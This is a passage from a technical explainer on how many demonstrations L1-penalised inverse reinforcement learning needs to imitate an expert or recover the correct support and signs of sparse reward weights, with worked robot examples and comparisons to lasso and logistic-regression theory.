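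So the inequality guarantees imitation. Its proof doesn't use the curvature matrix H, and it doesn't require an incoherence condition, a minimum size for the nonzero weights, or identifiable true weights. The same steps work with any other weight vector in place of θ*. For the robot, (1, 0, 1) gives a tighter bound than the true weights (2, 1, 0) because its L1 norm is smaller.

The bound is rather loose. With λ = 0.05 and an L1 norm of 3, it caps the divergence at 0.3, which guarantees only that no event's probability is off by more than 39 percentage points. Expected returns have a simpler bound. The learned counts are within λ of the demonstrated counts, which are within λ of the expert's expected counts, so the two policies' expected returns under the true weights differ by at most $2\lambda\|\theta^*\|_1$. This bound holds even if the expert isn't soft-optimal.

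The L1 bound also shrinks more slowly, like $1/\sqrt n$, whereas Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain 1/n without the penalty. With deterministic transitions and a correct model, the expected divergence approaches p/(2n) as n grows. The faster rate comes from the curvature of the loss. Near θ*, a gradient error moves the estimate by a proportional amount, and the loss rises with the square of that amount. But their result requires H to be invertible and n to be large enough for this local approximation to hold, and it grows with p instead of log p. For a million features, with B = 1 and an L1 norm of 3, p/(2n) falls below the L1 bound only after about 200 million shifts.

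Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that the factor p is unavoidable if the true weights could be any vector near some given point. For large n, no estimator can then guarantee a squared error in the weights, measured by H, smaller than a constant times p/n. Doing better requires an assumption about the weights, such as sparsity. For pairwise choices, Yao and colleagues' k log(p/k)/n combines the faster 1/n rate with the logarithm.

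### Where the logarithm first appeared

The union-bound argument predates most of the theory around it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm for finding a policy that performs about as well as the expert under an unknown linear reward. The algorithm finds the reward weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is small. Some mixture of these policies then nearly matches the expert's feature counts.

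They assume that each feature lies between 0 and 1 at every step and that the absolute true weights sum to at most 1. With discount factor γ, they prove that the return is within ε of the expert's, with probability 1 − δ, given

$$n\ge\frac{2p}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2p}{\delta}$$

trajectories. The logarithm comes from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, as above. The extra p in front comes from measuring the mismatch in Euclidean distance. To keep the whole error vector short, the proof requires each count to be accurate to $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt p)$. If ε is 5% of the largest possible return and δ is 0.05, the formula asks for about 8.5 million trajectories with 1,000 features and 14 billion with a million.

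In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed that factor. They treat the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the reward weights that make the learner look worst relative to the expert. The adversary's weights start out equal. In each round, the algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards features on which that policy falls short of the expert by multiplying each weight by its own factor. Their bound is

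$$n\ge\frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2p}{\delta},$$

where ε′ is ε/3 if planning is exact and the trajectories are long enough. For the same two cases this gives about 76,000 and 126,000 trajectories. The number of rounds also grows with log p instead of p log p. The lower demonstration count probably isn't due to the new algorithm, however. Syed and Schapire believe, citing a personal communication from Abbeel, that their sharper analysis applies to the older method too.

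Their policy can even outperform the expert because they assume that the analyst knows the sign of every feature's effect, so the learner can aim to collect more of every good feature than the expert did. But the signs are half of what exact recovery is supposed to find. An analyst who doesn't know them can include each feature twice, once with its sign reversed, which barely changes log p. The adversary can then penalise a deviation in either direction, so the learner can only aim to match the expert.

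Neither method was designed to find the true weights, and Abbeel and Ng say that theirs may not recover the reward. In one experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of several styles. When the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, the learned weight was 0.0094 on collisions and 0.8126 on the middle lane. The true collision weight for a driver who ignores other cars is zero. The learned weight is close to that, but because it isn't exactly zero, it wrongly includes collisions in the support.

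In another experiment, they divided a 128-by-128 grid into 64 regions with one feature each, and gave each region a nonzero weight with probability 0.1. The algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they told it which features had nonzero weights (the support) than when it used all 64. The union bound would predict only a modest saving, since log p changes slowly, but it is a worst-case bound and gives little information about the actual difference.

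The L1 penalty has a parallel history in density estimation, where the task is to learn a probability distribution from samples. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2004), in *Performance Guarantees for Regularized Maximum Entropy Density Estimation*, presented guarantees for this problem, which they expanded in 2007. They wanted to map where species live, often from a hundred or fewer recorded sightings and a very large number of possible features. For features between 0 and 1, Dudík and colleagues prove that the penalised estimate's expected log loss exceeds that of any distribution proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot\phi)$ by at most

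$$\|\theta\|_1\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2p/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This is the bound $2\lambda\|\theta\|_1$ again, with λ set by Hoeffding's inequality for a range of 1 instead of 2. It applies directly to a robot with deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, because the probability of a soft-optimal trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its return. With random transitions, the probability no longer has that simple form, but the argument still holds for the loss used here.

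Dudík and colleagues also compare the L1 penalty with a Euclidean-norm penalty. If irrelevant features are added while the relevant weights stay fixed, the Euclidean guarantee worsens in proportion to $\sqrt p$ and the L1 guarantee in proportion to $\sqrt{\log p}$. They caution that the Euclidean penalty may do better in practice than its guarantee. They mention that L1 favours sparse solutions, but they don't analyse which features it selects.

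### What the logarithm leaves out

Longer demonstrations can make B much larger. If a shift consists of ten trips and each feature changes by at most 1 per trip, B is 10. Keeping the error in the total below 0.05 then takes about 848,000 shifts for 1,000 features, a hundred times as many as before. Allowing an error of 0.5 per shift, or 0.05 per trip, still takes only 8,480. These counts cover the worst case, in which all ten trips in a shift could go the same way. If the trips are independent, the number of shifts for a tolerance of 0.05 falls to about 85,000. In the discounted bounds, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ plays the same role as B².

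The size of the true weights also matters. Doubling every weight doubles $\|\theta^*\|_1$, so keeping the same bound takes four times as many shifts. The number of relevant features k doesn't appear in the bound. A thousand weights of 0.003 have the same L1 norm as one weight of 2 and one of 1, so the guarantee is the same for both. The proof requires a small L1 norm, which a sparse vector may not have.

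Units affect both quantities. If the log records the corridor in metres, a single λ large enough for the errors in the corridor feature is far too large for the coffee feature. Dudík and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each feature its own penalty, based mainly on its standard deviation in the sample. A feature that equals 1 on one shift in a hundred has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its average is more precise than Hoeffding's inequality guarantees. Setting penalties this way is close to the common practice of standardising features, and their theorem gives a reason for that practice, at least when the goal is prediction.

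Hoeffding's inequality also requires the trajectories to be independent of each other. Choices within a shift can depend on each other in any way, since the whole shift counts as one sample. But if the person steers the robot the same way for ten shifts at a time, 8,480 shifts contain only 848 independent ones, and the tolerance for 1,000 features rises from 0.05 to about 0.16. Demonstrations from one person in one week could easily be dependent in this way, and the formula would not show it.

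Finally, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the estimate has the correct support. In the earlier one-decision robot example, the true weights on coffee, mail and corridor are (2, 1, 0). With unlimited data and λ = 0.05, the L1 estimate is about (0.92, 0, 0.56). The resulting policy fetches coffee 61.5% of the time, fetches mail 24.5% and stays put 14%, compared with 66.5%, 24.5% and 9% for the expert. The divergence is 0.012, far below the bound of 0.3, but the estimated support includes the corridor instead of mail.

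## How does a proof of exact support and sign recovery work?

In the last example, the penalised estimate predicted the expert's behaviour well but still had the corridor in its support instead of mail. A proof of exact recovery must show that no irrelevant feature enters the support and that no relevant feature drops out. The standard technique, the primal-dual witness, treats the true support S as known. The proof solves the smaller problem that uses only the features in S, then shows that the solution also solves the full problem over all p features. An analyst can't run this as an algorithm, because S is what they are trying to find. As Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010) point out in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, it is only a way to prove something about the estimate that ordinary optimisation returns.

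### The argument for linear regression

The simplest case is the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. Each of n measurements is a weighted sum of known feature values plus noise, $y_i=x_i\cdot\theta^*+w_i$. The lasso minimises half the average squared error plus the penalty. Let X be the table of feature values, so that the curvature matrix is $H=X^\top X/n$, which doesn't depend on θ. Let $W=X^\top w/n$ be the average product of each feature with the noise. It plays the part that the error Δ in the feature counts plays for demonstrations. A vector $\hat\theta$ is a minimiser exactly when

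$$H(\hat\theta-\theta^*)-W+\lambda z=0,$$

where $z_j$ is the sign of $\hat\theta_j$ if that weight is nonzero, and some number from −1 to 1 if it is zero. This z is a subgradient, which stands in for the slope of the absolute value at zero, where there is no single slope. The proof builds $\hat\theta$ and z together:

1. Minimise the penalised loss over weight vectors that are zero outside S. This gives $\hat\theta_S$.
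2. Read off $z_S$ from the equations for the features in S.
3. Set all the other weights to zero and solve the remaining equations for their $z_j$.
4. Check that each of these $z_j$ lies strictly between −1 and 1. All p equations then hold, and since the loss is convex, $\hat\theta$ minimises the full problem.
5. Check that each weight in $\hat\theta_S$ has the same sign as the true weight.

The inequality has to be strict because a feature with $z_j=1$ might have a nonzero weight in some other minimiser. If $|z_j|<1$ for every feature outside $S$ and the block $H_{SS}$ is invertible, the minimiser is unique.

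Solving the equations gives

$$\hat\theta_S-\theta^*_S=H_{SS}^{-1}(W_S-\lambda z_S),\qquad z_j=a_j\cdot z_S+\frac{W_j-a_j\cdot W_S}{\lambda},\qquad a_j=H_{jS}H_{SS}^{-1}.$$

Lee, Sun and Taylor (2013), in *On model selection consistency of regularized M-estimators*, explain that the vector $a_j$ contains the coefficients from regressing the irrelevant feature j on the relevant ones. The penalty shrinks the weights on the relevant features, which leaves part of their effect unexplained, and an irrelevant feature that resembles them can account for it. The term $a_j\cdot z_S$ measures how much of that effect feature j can account for.

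We can solve for the relevant weights only if the block $H_{SS}$ is invertible. The full matrix $H$ need not be invertible, which matters because in regression it never is when there are more features than measurements.

The incoherence condition requires the absolute values in $a_j$ to add up to at most 1 − α for every irrelevant feature, for some margin α > 0. This keeps $a_j\cdot z_S$ away from ±1 and leaves room of size α for noise. The noise term is at most $(2-\alpha)\max_j|W_j|/\lambda$, so the check on the irrelevant features succeeds if

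$$\lambda>\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\max_j|W_j|.$$

By the union bound, the largest of the p noise terms is of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$, and that is where log p enters.

The minimum-weight condition matters only for the signs. The penalty moves the relevant weights by $\lambda H_{SS}^{-1}z_S$ and the noise moves them by $H_{SS}^{-1}W_S$. Every true nonzero weight has to be larger in magnitude than the combined shift, or it may vanish or change sign. Without this condition, the estimate still excludes every irrelevant feature, but it may miss relevant features with small weights. The main theorem of Lee and colleagues guarantees only that the estimate excludes irrelevant features and is close to the true weights.

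### Why the corridor gets in

Suppose that coffee and mail are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and that corridor visits also have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with each of them:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.6\\0&1&0.6\\0.6&0.6&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The smallest eigenvalue is about 0.15, so H is invertible. No two weight vectors are behaviour-equivalent, and with unlimited data an unpenalised fit would find the true weights exactly. But the coefficients for the corridor are (0.6, 0.6). If the person likes both coffee and mail, $z_S=(1,1)$ and the corridor's subgradient would have to be 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1. If the person likes coffee and dislikes mail, the two contributions cancel and the subgradient is 0.

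The table gives the exact L1 estimates with no noise at all.

| λ | True weights (1, 1, 0) | True weights (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 0.7 | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0.3, −0.3, 0) |
| 0.1 | (0.857, 0.857, 0.071) | (0.9, −0.9, 0) |
| 0.01 | (0.986, 0.986, 0.007) | (0.99, −0.99, 0) |

With equal positive weights, the corridor is the first feature to enter as λ falls, and it stays in. Its weight settles at about 0.71λ, so the estimate converges to the true weights as λ approaches zero, but its support is wrong at every positive λ. Setting λ = 0 would correct the support only with unlimited data, because an unpenalised fit to finite data would have almost no exact zeros.

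Wainwright proves that, for the lasso, the conditions on the subgradients and signs are necessary as well as sufficient. Adding Gaussian noise doesn't help, because the corridor's subgradient is then distributed symmetrically around 1.2 and falls between −1 and 1 less than half the time, whatever λ and n are. Unequal weights, such as (2, 1, 0), don't help either, because only the signs of the relevant weights enter the formula.

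Like the null-space condition, the usual incoherence condition covers every combination of signs. This H would fail it even for the person who dislikes mail, although the L1 estimate is correct in that case. An analyst who knows the signs can use the weaker requirement that $|a_j\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\theta^*_S)|$ be below 1.

### Where the factor k comes from

Wainwright's threshold for independent Gaussian features, 2k log(p − k) + k + 1 measurements, follows from the formula for $z_j$. The features are uncorrelated in expectation, but in any finite sample an irrelevant feature is slightly correlated with each relevant one by chance. The k chance correlations, with random signs, give $z_j$ a variance of about k/(n − k − 1), even when the measurement noise is negligible. The largest of p − k such Gaussian quantities is about $\sqrt{2\log(p-k)}$ standard deviations. Requiring it to stay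 below 1 gives

$$\frac{2k\log(p-k)}{n-k-1}<1,$$

which is the threshold. In simulations with 128, 256 and 512 features and 200 trials per point, Wainwright finds that the success rate climbs steeply from zero around this value, and more steeply for larger problems.

The theory is less exact for correlated features. Wainwright proves that the lasso fails when the sample size is below one multiple of the leading term 2k log(p − k) and succeeds when it is above another. The multiples depend on the incoherence margin and the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. For features arranged in a row, with a correlation of 0.1 between neighbours, 0.01 between second neighbours and so on, his formulas give multiples of about 0.13 and 2.3, an eighteenfold gap even though the correlation is mild.

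### The same argument for a soft-optimal expert

For demonstrations, the subgradient $z_j$ is the difference between the demonstrated and predicted counts of feature j, divided by λ. In the witness argument, we fit the reward using only the features in S, then check whether the resulting policy also matches the demonstrated counts of all the other features to within λ.

The new difficulty is that H changes with θ, because a different reward leads to a different policy. Expanding the gradient around the true weights gives the same equations as for the lasso, with Δ in place of W and a remainder that grows with the square of the estimation error. The proof must show that this remainder is small compared with λ.

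Li, Scarlett and colleagues (2014), in *Sparsistency of ℓ1-Regularized M-Estimators*, prove a theorem for convex losses of this kind. They don't treat inverse reinforcement learning, so what follows applies their general theorem to the soft-optimal expert's loss and is not a published result about rewards. Let h be the smallest eigenvalue of $H_{SS}$ at the true weights. Let K bound how fast the curvature changes near θ*, in the sense that for any change u to the relevant weights, the second derivative of each feature's expected count along u is at most $K\|u\|_2^2$. Then the penalised estimate is unique and has the right support and signs if

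- $H_{SS}$ is invertible, so that h > 0,
- the incoherence condition holds with margin α,
- the largest error in the feature counts is at most αλ/4,
- λ is below $\alpha h^2/\big(4(\alpha+4)^2Kk\big)$,
- every nonzero true weight exceeds $(\alpha+4)\sqrt k\,\lambda/h$.

The upper limit on λ keeps the remainder small. The penalty shifts the relevant weights by at most $(\alpha+4)\sqrt k\,\lambda/h$ in Euclidean distance. The remainder is at most K times the square of this bound, and it has to stay below αλ/4. For the lasso, K is zero, so this limit disappears.

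K can be bounded using a result from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), who show that the third derivative of the loss is an expected product of three advantages, each summed over the shift. Suppose the transitions are deterministic, the entropy weight is 1, and every feature's total over a shift, and over any remaining part of it, lies between −B and B. Then the summed advantage of one feature is at most 2B in absolute value, so K is at most 2B times the largest eigenvalue of $H_{SS}$ near the true weights. They call this kind of control pseudo-self-concordance. When B = 1, for example, changing the coffee weight by 0.1 can change the curvature in any direction by at most a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or about 22%. With random transitions, the bound on the summed advantage can grow in proportion to the number of steps, and K can grow with it.

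Combining the limits on λ with the union bound on Δ gives a sufficient number of demonstrations:

$$n>\frac{512\,(\alpha+4)^4}{\alpha^4h^4}\,B^2K^2\,k^2\log\frac{2p}{\delta}.$$

The minimum-weight condition also requires n to grow as k log p divided by the square of the smallest nonzero weight. The required n therefore grows with the logarithm of p and, if K stays fixed, with the square of k. If the relevant features tend to rise and fall together, the largest eigenvalue of $H_{SS}$ can grow in proportion to k, and the bound then grows as k⁴.

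One part of the argument is easier than in regression because H, the second derivative of the smooth loss, doesn't depend on the data. An analyst who knows the environment can therefore use the exact H, which avoids the chance correlations that produce the lasso's factor of k. If the analyst has to estimate the transition probabilities, H has sampling error and this advantage shrinks.

### How many demonstrations this means

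The closest well-studied case is logistic regression, which amounts to a soft-optimal expert who makes a single choice between two options. Ravikumar and colleagues use it to find which of p yes-or-no variables, such as the votes of p politicians, directly influence each other. They regress each variable on all the others with an L1 penalty. Here k is the largest number of direct influences on any one variable.

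| Setting | Sufficient sample size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, independent Gaussian features | 2k log(p − k) + k + 1, also necessary as the problem grows | Wainwright |
| Lasso, fixed feature values | much larger than k log p | Li and colleagues |
| Logistic regression, assumptions about the expected H | constant × k³ log p | Ravikumar and colleagues |
| Logistic regression, assumptions about the sample H | constant × k² log p | Ravikumar and colleagues |
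| Soft-optimal expert in a known environment | constant × K²k² log p | application of the theorem by Li and colleagues |

The third row has an extra factor of k because the proof must show that incoherence carries over from the expected matrix to the sample matrix. The factor is not needed when the expert is soft-optimal and the environment is known.

The powers of k probably reflect the proofs more than the estimator. For the same method, the proof in a conference version of the work by Ravikumar and colleagues needed a sample size of order k⁶ log k + k⁵ log p. *High-dimensional Ising model selection* reduced this to k³ log p, and experiments in an earlier report of the work, *High-Dimensional Graphical Model Selection Using ℓ1-Regularized Logistic Regression* (2008), suggest that the true threshold on star-shaped graphs is of order k log p.

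The constants are a bigger problem in practice. Suppose a shift consists of 1,000 separate decisions, each setting a different one of the 1,000 features to +1 or −1. The person gives two features a weight of 0.5 and the rest 0. The features are independent, so incoherence holds with almost the largest possible margin. For a 5% chance of failure, the general theorem requires about 20 million shifts.

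A direct calculation shows that far fewer shifts are enough. In this example, the penalised estimate gives a feature a nonzero weight exactly when its average is more than λ from zero. The expected average is 0.46 for the two relevant features and 0 for the others. With λ = 0.23, the estimate has the correct support and signs whenever all 1,000 averages are within 0.23 of their expected values, which takes about 400 shifts by Hoeffding's inequality. With a million features, it takes about 660. The logarithm in the general theorem is a useful guide to how the requirement grows with the number of features, but the theorem's constant is too loose for planning data collection.

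### What no method can avoid

A different estimator might need fewer demonstrations, but there is a minimum that no estimator can go below. There are 499,500 ways to choose two relevant features out of 1,000, so identifying the right pair takes log 499,500, or about 13.1, units of information (in natural logarithms). In the example with 1,000 decisions, the divergence between the expert's shifts and those of someone who chooses at random is 0.22, so a demonstration of one shift provides at most 0.22 units of information about which pair is relevant.

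Fano's inequality, which links information to the chance of guessing wrong, then implies that any method with at most a 5% chance of failure for every pair needs more than 50 shifts, even if it tries every possible pair. The L1 penalty needs at most about 400 shifts, so in this favourable case it is within a factor of eight of the best possible.

In general, the information needed to identify the support grows as k log(p/k), because of the number of possible supports. Larger weights make each demonstration more informative, since they move the expert further from random behaviour. If k and the size of the weights stay fixed, the number of demonstrations any method needs must therefore grow at least logarithmically in p. *High-Dimensional Graphical Model Selection* draws the same conclusion for graphs where each variable has a bounded number of neighbours, and its upper bound for these graphs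 matches known lower bounds up to a constant.

Exhaustive search also does not require incoherence, but it takes more computing time. Ravikumar and colleagues describe a search method by Bresler, Mossel and Sly that recovers such graphs from a number of samples proportional to log p, but takes on the order of $p^{k+1}$ steps. With 300 features and k = 5, that is about 7 × 10¹⁴ steps.

### The building and the expert create the correlations

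Theorems about regression often assume a random design, in which feature values come from a convenient distribution such as independent Gaussians. A statistician can sometimes arrange this by choosing what to measure. In inverse reinforcement learning, the feature counts depend on the environment and the expert's choices, so irrelevant features may be related to relevant ones.

The one-decision robot shows how a floor plan sets the incoherence sum. Let D be the probability that the robot stays put and E the probability that it crosses the corridor empty-handed. On an errand the corridor count is 1. Otherwise it averages E/(D + E). Regressing the corridor count on the two errands therefore gives each a coefficient of D/(D + E), and the incoherence sum is

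$$\frac{2D}{D+E}.$$

If the corridor has zero weight, staying put and crossing empty-handed have equal reward, and a soft-optimal expert chooses each available version equally often. The sum then depends only on the number of versions. The last column assumes that coffee and mail both have positive weights and that λ is small enough not to remove them.

| Options besides the two errands | Is H invertible? | Incoherence sum | Support with unlimited data |
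|---|---|---|---|
| one dock | no | 2 | wrong |
| two docks, one empty crossing | yes | 1.33 | wrong |
| one dock, one empty crossing | yes | 1 | right, but on the boundary |
| one dock, two empty crossings | yes | 0.67 | right |

The third row is the second building from earlier, where allowing an empty crossing made the weights identifiable. Identifiability is not enough for the L1 penalty. On the boundary, the slightest sampling error decides whether the corridor enters the estimated support, and more data doesn't remove this sensitivity. In the last building, with true weights (1, 1, 0) and λ = 0.05, the estimate is about (0.58, 0.58, 0). The support and signs are right, but the penalty has shrunk both nonzero weights by over 40%. If the coffee and mail weights had both been below 0.41, the same penalty would have set them to zero.

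Incoherence can also depend on the expert's weights θ, whereas the kernel of H does not. Suppose the robot in the third building has the added option of carrying coffee and mail on the same trip. The incoherence sum is then 0.57 for an expert who chooses at random and 0.37 for one with weights (1, 1, 0). The analyst therefore has to check incoherence at the expert's actual weights.

Those weights are unknown, so the check is somewhat circular, but if the dynamics are known, it is still useful for testing candidate rewards. Suppose the L1 estimate selects coffee, mail and the corridor. The analyst can treat {coffee, mail} as the possible truth, refit those two weights, compute H from the resulting policy, and look at the corridor's coefficients. If they add up to more than 1, the L1 estimate would have included the corridor even if the person didn't care about it, so its presence is weak evidence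 that it matters. The analyst can also simulate demonstrations from the candidate reward, fit them with the same penalty, and count how often the fit selects the right features.

### Ways around incoherence

Several methods can recover the support when incoherence fails, but none can separate behaviour-equivalent rewards. The comparison below uses the example with covariances of 0.6, where the true weights are (1, 1, 0) and the plain L1 estimate at λ = 0.1 is (0.857, 0.857, 0.071).

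Thresholding deletes every weight below a chosen cut-off. A cut-off of λ removes the corridor, whose estimated weight is 0.71λ. It keeps coffee and mail as long as their true weights exceed about 2.43λ, because the penalty lowers each of them by 1.43λ. The analyst therefore needs a reliable bound on the estimation error to set the cut-off, and the relevant weights must be large enough to stay above the cut-off despite that error. As H gets closer to singular, the error grows and the cut-off has to rise.

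Adaptive weights give each feature $j$ its own penalty, $\lambda c_j$. The corridor is then excluded when $0.6\,c_{\text{coffee}}+0.6\,c_{\text{mail}}<c_{\text{corridor}}$. A common choice is to fit once, then make each penalty inversely proportional to the first estimate. Here that gives multipliers of about 1.17, 1.17 and 14, so the condition holds easily (1.4 < 14). But the first fit has to be good. If it drops a relevant feature, that feature's second penalty is infinite, and if it gives the corridor a large weight, the second fit will penalise the corridor too little.

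Changing units has the same effect. Counting corridor visits in pairs is equivalent to doubling the corridor's penalty. The incoherence sum falls from 1.2 to 0.6, so the plain L1 estimate becomes correct. This change of units would be a poor choice if the person cared about the corridor.

Non-convex penalties address the cause of the problem, which is that L1 keeps shrinking large weights. Consider a penalty whose slope starts at λ, falls steadily to zero at a weight of 7λ, and stays at zero beyond that. This penalty does not shrink relevant weights larger than 7λ, so the term $a_j\cdot z_S$ disappears from the formula for the corridor's subgradient, leaving only noise. At λ = 0.1 with unlimited data, the estimate is exactly (1, 1, 0). *Support recovery without incoherence* (2014) uses the primal-dual witness to study penalties of this general kind, and allows the loss to be non-convex as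 well. It also limits the L1 norm of the weights to ensure that a minimum exists.

The penalty requires a stronger minimum-weight condition and makes the optimisation problem harder. It bends downwards, and if it bends faster than the loss curves upwards, there may be several local minima. In the example, the loss has a curvature of at least 0.15, just above the penalty's 1/7, so there is a single minimum. If the smallest curvature were 0.01, guaranteeing a single minimum would require a penalty that flattens out only beyond 100λ, and few true weights might be that large.

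Stability selection fits the L1 estimate on many random halves of the demonstrations and keeps the features that appear in most of the fits. This is good at removing features selected by chance, but not the corridor. Its subgradient is centred on 1.2 in every half, so the corridor will appear in more than half of the fits, and in nearly all when noise is small. Varying the penalties at random helps more. If each feature's multiplier is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the inequality above excludes the corridor in three-eighths of the noiseless fits, whereas coffee and mail appear in all of them. Keeping only features that appear in at least, say, 80% of the fits would then give the right support. The method works if irrelevant features are selected less often than relevant ones, which depends on H and can't be confirmed from the selection frequencies alone.

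The witness argument can be extended to models with unpenalised parameters, and *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for rankings. With demonstrations, analysts can also leave the penalty alone and change the environment. Adding a second destination for empty crossings lowers the corridor's incoherence sum from 1 to 0.67, and an analyst with a model of the building can calculate this before anyone steers the robot. The calculation covers only the candidate supports the analyst checks, and a change that makes the corridor less correlated with the errands may create a new correlation elsewhere.

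## What has been proved for inverse reinforcement learning with an L1 penalty?

Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and in 2000 he and Ng proposed a linear programme for it with an L1 penalty. The programme assumes that the expert is optimal and that the analyst knows the expert's policy. It learns a separate reward for each state. This is a linear reward with one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, so p is the number of states.

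To write the programme down, take a state i and an action a that the expert doesn't choose there. Replacing a with the expert's action changes how much time the robot can expect to spend in each state afterwards. With later steps discounted, these p changes form the list

$$F_{ia}=\big(P_E(i)-P_a(i)\big)\,(I-\gamma P_E)^{-1}.$$

Here $P_E(i)$ and $P_a(i)$ are the next-state probabilities under the two actions, $P_E$ is the table of these probabilities for the expert's action in every state, and γ is the discount factor. The product $F_{ia}\cdot R$ is the advantage of the expert's action over a, divided by γ. Komanduru and Honorio restate Ng and Russell's programme as

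$$\max_R\;\sum_i\min_a F_{ia}\cdot R-\lambda\|R\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad F_{ia}\cdot R\ge0,\;\;|R_j|\le R_{\max}.$$

The first term favours rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best one by a wide margin, and the second favours sparse rewards.

Suppose a robot moves between two offices and a storeroom. From any room, one action takes it to one of the offices at random and the other takes it to the storeroom. The person values each office at 1 and the storeroom at 0, so the expert always heads for the offices. In every room F is then (½, ½, −1), and the solution depends on λ:

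| λ | Learned reward: office, office, storeroom |
|---|---|
| below 1.5 | (R_max, R_max, −R_max) |
| between 1.5 and 3 | (0, 0, −R_max) |
| above 3 | (0, 0, 0) |

No λ gives a positive multiple of the true reward, (1, 1, 0), even though the analyst knows the environment and the policy exactly. The reward (0, 0, −1) is the true reward minus 1 in every room. Subtracting a constant never changes which action is best here, so the analyst can't infer the constant from the behaviour, and the penalty determines it.

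Komanduru and Honorio point out that earlier methods, including this one, had no guarantee that a reward learned from estimated transition probabilities also works for the true ones. It may not, because the constraints allow ties, and a reward that only ties under the estimated probabilities can easily fail under the true ones.

### A margin for estimation error

Komanduru and Honorio treat each list $F_{ia}$ as a point in p-dimensional space. A reward makes the expert's policy optimal when no point lies on the wrong side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to that reward. Whether such a reward exists depends on the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

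| Where the origin lies | Rewards that make the expert's policy optimal | Effect of estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| inside the hull | none except zero | no solution to find |
| on the boundary of the hull | some, but always with a tie | any error can create or destroy solutions |
| outside the hull | infinitely many, some without ties | harmless if small enough |

A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so "none except zero" isn't quite right. All the points therefore lie in the plane of lists that sum to zero, and the origin can't be strictly inside their hull in p dimensions. The classification still works within that plane if we ignore constant rewards.

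The theorem covers problems where the origin lies outside the hull. For these problems, the separation margin β measures how strongly a reward can favour the expert's actions. A problem has margin β if some reward $R^*$ with an L1 norm of 1 satisfies $F_{ia}\cdot R^*\ge\beta$ for every state and every alternative action. In the three-room example, the reward (0, 0, −1) gives the largest margin, β = 1.

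With estimates $\hat F_{ia}$ in place of the true lists, Komanduru and Honorio solve

$$\min_R\|R\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat F_{ia}\cdot R\ge1.$$

This is an L1-norm support vector machine, a method that separates points with a margin. Requiring a margin of 1 rules out zero and constant rewards, and there is no λ to choose.

The proof that small errors are harmless takes three steps. Let ε be the largest error in any entry of any $\hat F_{ia}$. By Hölder's inequality, replacing $\hat F_{ia}$ with $F_{ia}$ changes its product with a reward R by at most $\varepsilon\|R\|_1$.

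1. On the estimated lists, $R^*$ still has a margin of at least β − ε. If ε is below β, the scaled reward $R^*/(\beta-\varepsilon)$ therefore satisfies the constraints.
2. The solution $\hat R$ has the smallest norm among all rewards that satisfy them, so $\|\hat R\|_1\le 1/(\beta-\varepsilon)$.
3. On the true lists,

$$F_{ia}\cdot\hat R\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon\|\hat R\|_1\;\ge\;1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta-\varepsilon}=\frac{\beta-2\varepsilon}{\beta-\varepsilon}.$$

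The last expression is at least zero when ε ≤ β/2, so the expert's policy is optimal under $\hat R$ in the true environment. When ε = β/2, other actions may tie with the expert's. When ε ≤ β/3, the expert's action has an advantage of at least ½ on this scale.

The L1 norm matters here because Hölder's inequality pairs it with the largest error, as it did for feature counts. These steps do not require the true reward to be sparse.

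### How many samples the margin requires

The remaining work is to bound ε. Suppose every estimated transition probability is within η of the true one. An error of η per step adds up over several steps, and Komanduru and Honorio show that the probabilities of where the robot will be after t steps are off by at most ((t − 1)p + 1)η. Summing over all future steps with discounting gives

$$\varepsilon\le 2\eta\,\frac{(p-1)\gamma+1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

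For q actions, they combine this with a bound on η that holds with probability 1 − δ. The sufficient number of sampled transitions is

$$m\ge\frac{64}{\alpha\beta^2}\left(\frac{(p-1)\gamma+1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)^2\log\frac{4pq}{\delta},$$

where every state must be reachable from the starting state in one step with probability at least α. They summarise this as p² log(pq)/β², or n² log(nk)/β² in their letters. But p states have to share a total probability of 1, so α is at most 1/p. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as p³ log(pq) for a fixed margin.

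The formula gives about 1.4 billion samples for 7 states, 7 actions, a discount factor of 0.1, β = 0.0032, α = 1/7 and δ = 0.05. A discount factor of 0.1 makes this an easy case, because a reward two steps later counts for only 1% of its value. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same β, the formula gives about 150 trillion samples.

The published version improves the preprint's bound. If each action can lead from any state to at most d others, Komanduru and Honorio replace p with d in the large bracket, so the summary becomes d² log(pq)/β². For a robot with 100 rooms, four possible next rooms per action and a discount factor of 0.9, this reduces the bound by a factor of about 590.

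However, the reachability assumption partly undoes the improvement. In the preprint's proof, a single action can reach every state from the starting state, so d equals p there. The smaller bound makes more sense if each trajectory starts in a random state, as in the paper's experiments, and α is the smallest starting probability.

The factor p² probably comes more from the proof than from the problem. The proof bounds the total error in a row of transition probabilities by p times the largest single error, but for a fixed number of samples the total error typically grows only as √p. A direct bound on the total error would probably replace p² with p.

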